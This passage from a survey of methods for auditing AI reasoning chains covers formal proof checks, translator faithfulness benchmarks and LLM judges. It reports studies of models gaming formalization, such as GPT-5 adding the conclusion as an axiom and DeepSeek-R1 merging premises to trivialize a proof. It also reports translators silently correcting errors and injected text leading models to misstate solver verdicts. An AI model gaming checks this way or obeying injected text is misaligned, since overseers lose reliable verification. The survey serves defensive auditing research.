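| Not proved | The prover found no proof in 16 attempts. |

A step reported as "not proved" may still be true, since the translation may be faulty or the proof too hard to find. Safe would report the same state for step 2 of the courier chain, which claims that 2 × 7 is 16, as for a true statement that the prover can't prove. An auditor can often tell the two apart by also asking for a proof of the negation, here that 2 × 7 is not 16. *Prove What You Can* leaves out any step that it cannot translate or prove, without counting the step against the model, and reports whether the chain is fully, partially or not validated.

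Safe uses a small neural network to convert the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1 for the whole chain. Liu and colleagues trained the network on chains with right and wrong answers, so the score estimates whether the answer is right. They then combined this score with one from a process reward model. The proofs remain available for inspection, but the combined score is a statistical estimate with no guarantee of correctness.

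In the test of Safe, several models wrote five solutions to each problem, and the scores were used to choose one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| Most common answer of five | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Lean states alone | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 |
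| Safe, using both scores | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| At least one of the five was right | 70.8 | 87.8 |

The Lean states alone did worse than the process reward model, but adding them to the model improved its choices by 1.9 and 0.6 percentage points. As with TaTToo, these results measure how well the method selects answers, not how many flawed steps it finds.

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on 43,652 steps from solutions to 500 problems. GPT-4o produced a well-formed theorem for 30,809 of them, or 70.6%, although the paper gives 72.2%. The prover found proofs for 25,017 of these theorems, or 57% of all the steps. A proof supports a step only if the theorem matches that step, and a language model rated nearly a fifth of the theorems as poor matches.

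The state of a single step only weakly indicates whether the final answer is right. Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to chains with a right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed on. This is unsurprising, because a chain can contain many correct steps and still go wrong at another.

Coverage also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues note that geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean. Only 873 of the theorems were in geometry, and the prover proved 72.3% of them, compared with about 82% in algebra and number theory. The method also requires a lot of computation, averaging about seven proof attempts per theorem. Limiting the prover to eight attempts per theorem reduced the average to fewer than three, and it still proved over 80% of the theorems.

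### Checking explanations of program code

Formal checks can also test a model's explanations of software. An explanation of a program is sound if the code supports the model's claims and the claims support its answer. Sistla and colleagues tested only whether the claims support the answer. They had a language model translate the claims into facts in Datalog, a simple logic language, and a program then applied fixed rules to those facts.

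The first test used 20 bugs in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value. The Datalog program could confirm an explanation only if the facts included a variable without a value, a path by which its contents reach another variable, and a place where the code uses that second variable. For one bug, the facts included `data_` having no value at line 375 of one file, its contents reaching `buffer` at line 2538 of another, and the code using `buffer` there.

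A model explained each of 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be sound. The check confirmed 36 of the sound explanations, covering 13 of the bugs, and none of the 12 unsound ones. The researchers extracted the facts from each explanation five times and merged the results, because the language model often left some out. When they extracted the facts only once, the check confirmed just 18 explanations.

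Sistla and colleagues argue that merging is safe because the formal checks will catch any inconsistencies. But the rule for these bugs only requires certain facts to be present, so an extra fact cannot turn a confirmation into a rejection. If the model invented a missing link between two variables, that link could only help a bad explanation pass.

In the second test, the model judged whether the two code fragments in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. Its answer was wrong for eight pairs, and the check gave a different result for six of them. In one pair, the original code called `has_value()` and the new version called `IsEmpty()`. The model treated these functions as exact opposites because of their names, but they were not. The check treats functions with different names as different unless it has evidence otherwise, so it reported that the fragments were not equivalent.

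The same caution led the check to reject three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement that a programmer had rewritten as an equivalent series of `if` statements. In the two errors it missed, the model had not retrieved all the relevant code and wrongly concluded that the fragments differed. The check used the same incomplete code and accepted the wrong conclusion.

The check reported "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs. A checker that always gave this verdict would have caught the same six errors and missed the same two, though it would have been right about 12 pairs instead of 15. The catches are therefore weak evidence that the check can tell good reasoning from bad. In this test, the check also took its facts from the code the model had retrieved, not from the model's written argument, so it was closer to a second opinion on the answer than an audit of the steps.

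### Steps that a solver cannot settle

Some steps use terms that have no precise meaning. If a step includes the phrase "heavy box", the translator can choose a threshold that isn't in the chain, such as 20 kg, or declare a property called `Heavy` and leave it undefined. The solver treats an undefined property only as a name, so it can prove nothing about heavy boxes beyond what follows from the premises. In the connexin example, the translator created a property called `HasDrugDeliveryPotential`, and Z3 would have returned the same verdicts if the property had been given an unrelated name.

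Other steps draw conclusions that are likely but not certain. A courier who delivered the last 50 orders on time will probably deliver the next one on time, but the record does not entail it. The solver will find the step unsupported unless someone adds a premise such as "this courier is always on time", which is stronger than the evidence supports. VeriCoT failed to translate a step in a tax-law chain because the step mentioned that there "might be" jurisdictional implications. When the model revised the chain, it dropped the remark, which the answer did not need. Such caveats can matter to a reader, however, and removing them makes a chain easier to verify but may hide what is uncertain.

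A step can also be true and well supported but irrelevant. The order in the courier example contains five boxes, so a solver will confirm that the number of boxes is odd, although this has nothing to do with the weight limit. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to train models to avoid steps that only repeat the premises, but this would not exclude the remark about odd numbers, which is new as well as true. Many solvers can list the premises that a proof used, so an auditor can see which steps the conclusion did not need. However, the model may have reached its answer in a different way from the proof.

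Some steps choose an approach, such as "let us try induction" or "consider only equilateral triangles". These decisions are neither true nor false, and Safe can mark them as needing no check. But a decision may rest on a claim that does need checking. For example, in a search for the largest area, considering only equilateral triangles is justified if no other triangle the problem allows has a larger area. The auditor can write out that claim and submit it to the solver or proof assistant as a separate step.

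## Checking that the formal translation matches the text

In methods such as VeriCoT and Safe, a language model translates the reasoning into the formulas that a solver or proof assistant checks. If the model silently corrects a mistake while translating, for example by writing 14 kg where the courier chain says 16 kg, the audit will report no error.

Translation mistakes are more common in incorrect steps, where they do the most damage. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation or its explanation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects such a statement as badly formed. The translator kept revising until Lean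 accepted its output, which fixed the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Any system that retries a translation until it compiles risks correcting mistakes in the same way.

### How FaithformBench tests a translator

One way to test a translator is to compare its output with reference translations, but these are expensive to produce and often wrong. *Ground False*, an analysis of errors in formal mathematics benchmarks, found that 56% of the items in one benchmark were unfaithful to the original text, and that the rate in six others ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%.

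Cornish and colleagues need no references because they check only whether the translation is true. A faithful translation must be true if the original step is valid and false if it is invalid. They built FaithformBench from 1,179 chains that human experts had found free of errors, on problems from school to olympiad level. GPT-5.2 split the chains into 12,784 steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on, and altered every step to make it invalid. Three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective. People checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement 95.9% of the time.

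Eight translators then turned both versions of each step into Lean. For every translation, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove both the statement and its negation. A well-formed translation can be wrong in three ways. In error induction, a valid step becomes a false formula. In silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true formula. In semantic drift, the formula has the correct truth value but a different meaning from the step.

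The benchmark cannot detect semantic drift. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

Cornish and colleagues combine the failures they can detect into a lower bound on unfaithfulness:

lower bound = ½ × false negative rate + ½ × false positive rate + failure rate

The false negative rate is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted. The false positive rate is the share of altered steps whose translation it proved. The failure rate is the share of all translations, original and altered, that were not well formed. The formula halves the first two rates because each covers half of the translations.

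Suppose a translator receives 100 steps and their 100 altered versions. The prover refutes 4 of the original steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 16 of the 200 translations are not well formed. The lower bound on the translator's failure rate is ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.25. Counting the failures directly gives the same result, since 4 + 30 + 16 = 50, which is a quarter of 200.

The true rate can be higher because the prover sometimes fails to prove either the statement or its negation, and because of semantic drift. The bound assumes that the alterations worked, but excluding those judged ineffective changed no score by more than 0.01.

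For an auditor, the parts of this formula matter more than the total. A translator that fails on 10% of its inputs and makes no other mistakes has a bound of 0.10, and so does one that never fails but silently corrects 20% of the altered steps. The first only reduces coverage, while the second causes the auditor to miss flaws.

### How a false step becomes a provable formula

In one problem from the benchmark, *x* is a real number and 3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. The altered step gives 51 instead. Kimina, a translator with 7 billion parameters, declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, because 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The statement "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51" is therefore true for every natural number *x*, and Lean accepted the proof.

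Logicians call such a proof vacuous. It would also work with 45 or 1,000 in place of 51. When Kimina translated the correct version of the step, it declared *x* to be a real number.

Other translators produced provable formulas in different ways:

| Altered step | Formal translation | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | StepFun replaced the wrong value with the right one |
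| The line segment is 12 units long (the correct length is 13) | 12 = 12 | GPT-5.2 left out the points and the distance formula |
| 1/(*n*² + 5*n* + 4) = 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)) | The same equation, with *n* a natural number | Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides are 0 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 used the claim as its own premise |

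Only StepFun corrected the mistake in the ordinary sense. The other translations count as silent corrections because they also cause an audit to pass a false step.

Error induction often happens when a translator leaves out a condition. In one problem, *a*, *b* and *c* are the roots of *x*³ + 3*x* − 1, and a step in the chain correctly gives *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 3. The translator Herald kept only the condition *abc* = 1. The prover refuted this version with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1, so an audit would have flagged a correct step as an error.

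### Which translators correct the most

Four of the eight translators were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. Of these, Goedel had the lowest false negative rate overall. It was also the only one to keep its failure rate below 10% on the three harder sets of problems. But on those sets it silently corrected more of the altered steps than the other three did. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned translators that best preserve valid steps are also the most likely to hide errors. They suspect this is a side effect of training the models to produce correct Lean proofs.

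Part of this pattern may come from how the rates are calculated. The false positive rate is a share of all altered steps, including those for which the translator produced nothing usable, so Herald, which failed most often, had fewer opportunities to correct anything. Four translators are also a small sample. Goedel still had the best overall score, followed by StepFun, Kimina and Herald.

The other four translators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, were general-purpose models, and they silently corrected fewer steps than the fine-tuned ones. Claude's and Gemini's bounds were lower than Goedel's on all four sets of problems. However, these models are much larger, and their prompt told them not to correct mistakes and included a false sum with a translation that kept the error. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the instruction.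 An auditor who uses a general-purpose model should include such an instruction, although it didn't always work on the students' proofs.

In a second version of the test, a script altered the steps, mostly by changing a number or an operator. On the harder problems, the prover then proved about 9 to 11 percentage points more of Goedel's translations of altered steps than in the first version. Cornish and colleagues think this is because a strong model can notice and fix these cruder mistakes more easily. Some of the increase may instead come from altered steps that were still true, since the script sometimes made changes like "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

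### Whether models exploit the gap

A model that writes both the formula and its proof could make the proof easier by changing the formula. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 using 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean and prove the conclusion, disprove it or answer "uncertain". A translation counted as gaming if its errors allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have. This definition depends only on the effect of the errors, so the study cannot show whether a model made them on purpose.

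When the models translated and proved in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When free to choose their answer, the models answered "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were right. The researchers then told the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. The models usually reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs unless the premises contradict each other. Depending on the model and the prompt, both attempts succeeded for 3–11% of problems, and many of these problems were faulty.

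Some prompts in this test also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. An LLM judge classified a sample of wrong answers and attributed 17 of 49 with the hint, and 12 of 75 without it, to unfaithful translations. The hint may have encouraged some gaming, but the numbers are small.

GPT-5 behaved differently when the researchers split the task into two stages, so that it first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. In 107 of 909 runs, it added an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed.

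DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to check is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated both sentences into the same formula, and wrote in its reasoning chain that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 kept the two sentences distinct and could not derive the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it still answered "uncertain".

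An auditor can detect an added axiom by comparing the formulas from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation leaves no difference between them, and the LLM judge missed it. The judge also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only the kinds of unfaithfulness that the study could detect.

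### Translators that solve the problem first

Even without gaming, a translator may work out an answer and carry it into the formal version. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to translate scheduling, planning and logic-grid problems into programs. The prompt told the model to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases the model began solving the problem in its reasoning chain, and it usually reached a complete answer.

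Most of the programs then computed the answer afresh. But of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the chain, and 47 of these simply printed it. Testing the output cannot detect this if the answer is right. Among the programs that simply printed the chain's answer, all 26 with a correct answer passed, and none of the 19 with a wrong answer did.

When the chain's answer was wrong, programs that computed the answer themselves were sometimes still correct. This was true of 27 of 84 such programs (32%), while 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain. That could happen if the model misunderstood the problem and built the misunderstanding into both the chain and the program.

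Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. A better method was to replace the values in the problem with placeholders and give the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the behaviour without lowering accuracy.

The same method could help prevent silent corrections. If the translator is given "two boxes at *A* kg weigh *B* kg", it can write 2 × *A* = *B* but can't detect that *B* is wrong. A program then fills in 7 and 16, and the step fails, as it should. However, Amonkar and colleagues did not test placeholders on flawed chains, and placeholders wouldn't help with a mistake in the logic, such as the unjustified "therefore" in the chain about regional sales.

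### Verified programs without a specification

Research on generated software shows that a successful verification can mean little if nobody checks what the verifier proved. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed other researchers' published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true of the result). Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. For the rest, Dafny still verified other properties, such as termination.

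The 1.9% figure does not measure the share of proofs that are meaningful. The model had little reason to write a postcondition because the example in the prompt had none. A useful postcondition can also fail this test. For instance, "the result is twice *x*" is a complete requirement, but it doesn't refer to any other definition.

A postcondition that refers to the specification doesn't guarantee much, because the specification may be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass. Vempaty and colleagues tested their system, Emergence AI's *VCG*, which rejects components whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause,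 along with errors in the tests or in converting the programs from Dafny to another language.

### From the verdict back to prose

After the solver finishes, a language model often explains the result to the user, and this step can introduce another error. In Huang and Deng (2026), *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, five small open models received a formula and the solver's correct verdict on whether it could be satisfied, and then had to report the conclusion. With neutral prompts, the models reversed the verdict in 4 of 240 cases, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

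The models gave the wrong conclusion much more often, in 61% of cases, when an attacker had placed misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it. A prompt that warned them about untrusted text reduced this to 14%, but attacks written to overcome the warning succeeded in 22% and 43% of cases. In more than half of the successful attacks without the warning, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion.

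In the study of students' proofs, four of the unfaithful cases involved an error in translating Lean back into prose. An auditor can avoid reversed verdicts by having ordinary software print the verdict next to the model's explanation.

### Testing for contradictory premises

To detect a vacuous proof, an auditor can use the solver to check whether all the premises can be true together. In Lean, the auditor can instead try to prove a contradiction from the premises alone. This would catch Kimina's translation of 3^*x* = 5, since no natural number satisfies the premise.

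The test will also flag some good steps, because a proof by contradiction deliberately assumes something that turns out to be impossible. The auditor has to check whether the contradiction was in the chain or came from the translator. The test misses translations that are trivial for other reasons, such as 12 = 12 or a claim that serves as its own premise.

A program can find many trivial translations by looking for identical expressions on both sides of an equation, or for a conclusion that also appears among the premises. *VerusEval* (2026) includes a test that checks for trivial specifications of generated software without comparing them to a correct specification.

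A program can also list every axiom that a Lean proof relies on. *ProofGate* reports that such an audit of 635 proofs by two systems found no unexpected axioms. However, a text-similarity measure flagged 15.2% of one set as not matching the English problem. Similarity scores can be wrong, but the result illustrates that a proof can pass every axiom check and still prove a different statement.

### Altering the step so that it ought to fail

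An auditor can apply the idea behind FaithformBench to a single chain. After a step passes, the auditor makes it clearly false and runs the same translator on it again. If the new version also passes, the translator is probably correcting mistakes or writing formulas that are trivially true, and the first pass is weak evidence that the step is correct. For the courier chain, the auditor could change 16 kg to 17 kg. If the translator writes 2 × 7 = 14 both times, it is correcting the arithmetic instead of translating it.

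The altered step's failure doesn't prove that the original translation was faithful. The translator may preserve an obvious mistake but correct a subtle one, or the reverse, so one alteration is not enough. The auditor must also check that each altered step is false. For example, claiming that the boxes weigh "less than 20 kg" instead of 16 kg would turn a false step into a true one.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) presents an automated method that also uses altered statements and tests provability in both directions. It reports better results than translating the formal version back into prose or asking an LLM judge.

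### Comparing independent translations

An auditor can also have several models translate the same step and compare the results. If one writes 2 × 7 = 16 and another writes 2 × 7 = 14, the auditor knows to check the text. If the formulas use the same names, a solver can test whether each one entails the other.

Checking whether several translations are logically equivalent is a weak test for plain calculations, because all true statements of arithmetic are logically equivalent. A solver would find 2 × 7 = 14 equivalent to 12 = 12, so the auditor should also compare the expressions themselves. Agreement is also poor evidence if all the translators tend to correct the same mistake in the text.

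*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) translated each logic question several times. The model drafted several plans for the translation and wrote a program for each. The method discarded any program that found no possible answer or more than one, then took a vote among the answers from the rest. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 78.4% of a set of law school admission questions, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier translation method tested. The filter relies on each question having exactly one correct option. A step in a reasoning chain has no such guarantee, so an auditor can use the voting but not this filter.

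### Translating the formula back into prose

A second model can translate the formula into plain English without seeing the original step, and a person or another model can then compare that translation with the step. This makes omissions easy to see. For example, if the step is about the length of a line segment but the translation is only "twelve equals twelve", the formula has left out the segment. The translation also lets people who cannot read Lean take part in the audit.

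But the second translation can introduce its own errors or leave out the detail that matters. A summary of Kimina's formula might omit that *x* is a natural number, and a reader could overlook this even if it were stated. A model making the comparison can miss such differences too, as the judge did with Max's design. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accept a translation only if it compiles and if judges from two different model families agree that it is faithful. This should reduce mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that both make.

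### Reading the premises

A person checking a translation should read the declared type of each variable, every premise and the conclusion, but doesn't need to read the proof, since Lean has already checked it. They should trace each premise to the question, the source document or an earlier step, and mark any that the translator added. In the problem about Olympic medals, this would reveal that a sentence about Tokyo had become a sentence about the Olympics.

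Such a review takes time, and the reader has to know the conventions of the formal language. The equation with *n* in the table above looks exactly like the step it translates. Its only fault is that *n* is a natural number, and a reader who didn't know how Lean divides natural numbers would see nothing wrong with it.

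## Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge can assess steps that code and solvers can't check. It can decide whether a 40 kg box counts as "heavy", accept the unstated premise that the courier's limit applies to the whole order, and point out that an odd number of boxes is irrelevant to the weight. But like a translator, it can also silently correct a mistake as it reads, and it can give a verdict without examining every step.

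### How auditors set up a judge

The auditor first decides how much of the reasoning to show the judge. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, the judge gets the information the agent had at one step and the agent's output at that step, but nothing from later steps. A judge of a whole chain can follow how the steps fit together, but it also sees the answer. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compared the two approaches on mathematical proofs. Judging the whole proof worked best, and asking about each highlighted step in turn did not improve the results.

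The auditor can also give the judge something to compare the chain with. The easiest case is comparing the final answer with an answer key, though this doesn't assess the steps. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compare answers about tables with the correct ones. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the incorrect ones.

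The judge can assess the reasoning against a reference solution or a rubric that lists what earns credit. Evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without either overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. Many of its worst errors involved polished proofs with basic logical mistakes. *RefGrader* (2025) also reports better grading with several reference solutions and a multi-step procedure. But *Scaling Generative Verifiers* found only a slight gain that was not statistically significant.

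A rubric can mislead a small model. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that deserved 2 points out of 7. Over 16 attempts, a small grader gave it an average of 1.94 without a rubric, but 7 every time with the rubric. The rubric offered credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle, and the grader awarded it even though the proof of that claim had failed. The strongest models were less prone to this error.

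Several judges can vote, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Under the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a correlation of 0.5 between the judges reduces this to 81.6%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, takes the lowest of three judges' scores when they are within a point of each other, because judges tend to be generous. For a 2026 olympiad, people then reviewed every solution.

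Finally, the auditor can use a process reward model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared one with a prompted judge built on the same model, testing whether each could find the first wrong step in a chain or report that there was none. The process reward model scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher on four sets of problems, but its best score was 58.3 out of 100. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because their training data contain too many steps labelled correct.

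### The VAIR study

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested judges on solutions whose flaws cannot be found by checking the final answer. Their dataset, VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Each keeps the answer from the original solution but contains one of four types of planted flaw.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Example |
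|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the question but not from the solution | The question gives no class size, but the solution starts from 24 students |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | The solution subtracts 20 from 24 before it has worked out the 20 |
| Missing step | Deleted a necessary step | The solution goes from "40 miles left" to "25 miles between the stops" |
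| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language | The number of trucks is 20 because no other number fits the collection |

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. When a solution was flawed, any lower grade counted as correct. Sun and colleagues also used two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. In a separate task, the models solved the original problems. A group of 195 people in the US did the same four tasks on a smaller set of problems.

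| | Solving the problem | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2–83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

When a solution was flawed but its answer was right, GPT o1 judged it correctly in 25.2% of cases, GPT 5 in 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 in 83.4%. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning well. The VAIR results show that a model able to solve the problem can still misjudge the reasoning.

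A judge can solve the problem itself, see that the answers differ and give a low grade without reading the steps closely. The high scores on wrong answers therefore don't show that the models found the flaws in those solutions.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because the participants saw only school-level problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also gave less than full marks to 17% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for the models, and a grader who marks down more solutions in general will catch more of the flawed ones.

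Process reward models had similar trouble. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four models correctly judged 42–68% of flawed solutions with right answers and 70–94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. They recognized most circular arguments but only 18–49% of solutions with a missing step.

One possible cause is the way developers label training data. To label a step automatically, they often have a model continue from that step many times and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a gap or a jumbled order, so a bad step may get a good label. Sun and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

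### Evidence that the right answer causes the error

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call answer confirmation bias. The judge works out the answer, sees that it matches the one in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the steps.

The first analysis used Claude Haiku 5.5 to sort the judges' own reasoning chains into categories. Judges often solved the problem themselves, and many either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and excused it. In the example with the missing step, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles it needed to subtract, but assumed the student had subtracted them "internally" and gave full marks. In another case, GPT-oss-20B wrote that the justification was incomplete, but passed the solution because the answer was right. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

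These labels are approximate, since they matched human labels in only about three quarters of 100 cases. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge's reasoning chain may not show what led to its verdict, so they examined the internal activations of four open models.

Sun and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the reasoning in a solution is valid. They trained it on solutions whose validity the model had judged correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of this kind, but it was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had judged valid. The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

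A simpler explanation for this result is that the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the validity, because the valid solutions in its training examples were exactly the ones the model went on to pass. A probe also trained on the misjudged solutions still did poorly on them overall, but the results varied by type of flaw. Such a probe recognized 84% of shuffled solutions as invalid, while GPT-oss-20B caught 23%. In these cases, the activations contained the information needed to detect the flaw, but the verdict did not reflect it.

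The most direct evidence comes from causal patching. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct, raised the final answer by one, and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then ran the model on the original solution with these activations in place of the usual ones. Depending on the model, 52–86% of the verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect". Writing the altered answer into the solution's text had a similar effect.

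This shows that the answer influences the verdict, but not that a judge would find the flaw if the right answer were absent, because a solution with a wrong answer should fail anyway. In one example, the patched model rejected a solution because a coefficient in the answer was 22 instead of 21, not because the argument was empty. Under the researchers' categories, this still counted as spotting the flaw. A useful control would be to patch the answers of sound solutions too. If the models rejected those just as often, the changed verdicts might show only that the models can notice a wrong answer.

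### Whether every planted flaw is a flaw

In the problem with the missing step, Henry cycles 60 miles. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart. It leaves out the subtraction, but 25 follows from the 40 it already found and the 15 given in the question. By the definitions in the first section, this step is valid and grounded, and a solver with the question among its premises would accept it.

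Human participants marked down about half of the solutions with missing steps, an accuracy that Sun and colleagues describe as near chance. But they marked down only 17% of sound solutions, so they were not guessing. When they didn't mark down a solution with a missing step, they had either missed the gap or thought it didn't matter.

The instructions were unclear about whether to penalize a missing step. The rubric gave full marks to an accurate and complete answer and listed "logical leaps" among the reasons for a grade of 1, but none of the six grading examples had a missing step. In a stricter prompt for the experiments on activations, Sun and colleagues told the judge to fail any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. The three open models for which they broke down results by type of flaw still caught only 14–41% of the missing steps.

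How to grade a shuffled solution is also debatable, because every statement in it can be true and a reader can put the statements back in order. Here the instructions were clear, since one of the examples was a shuffled solution graded 1. A judge that gave such a solution full marks did not follow the rubric, but this may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the claims are true.

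The judges were less reliable at catching missing premises, where the solution relies on facts that the question doesn't contain. The three open models caught 63–73% of these, compared with 88–100% of the circular arguments.

VAIR therefore shows that judges tend to be lenient when the answer is right, but its overall scores depend partly on how strict a judge ought to be. Its four types of flaw also don't include a plain false step, such as 2 × 7 = 16, followed by a right answer.

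### Other tests with planted errors and wrong reasons

Mittal and Arike did test judges on false steps. They took 450 mathematical chains in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed. The rest of the chain, including the answer, stayed the same. In one task, the judge saw the chain up to and including the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole chain and had to find the faulty step. They measured false alarms by running the same judges on the original chains.

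| Judge | Single step: faults found | Single step: false alarms | Whole chain: fault reported | Whole chain: right step named | Whole chain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Judges of whole chains reported most of the faults, but they also reported a fault in 40–55% of the sound chains. Their errors were therefore not simply due to leniency, which the VAIR results might suggest. When they reported a fault, they often named the wrong step.

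The faults that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols. This is a problem for an auditor because code and solvers can already check many symbolic steps, so a judge is most needed for the rest.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the chains and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, not from people.

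In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied arguments about whether a program was correct. One test used arguments that reached the right verdict but did not identify the program's actual errors. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument in 40.1% of these cases, compared with 76.8% on a broader set of flawed arguments about programs. Human experts scored 26.4% and 59.6%, respectively. Such low scores suggest that the arguments were hard to assess or that experts disagreed about the main fault.

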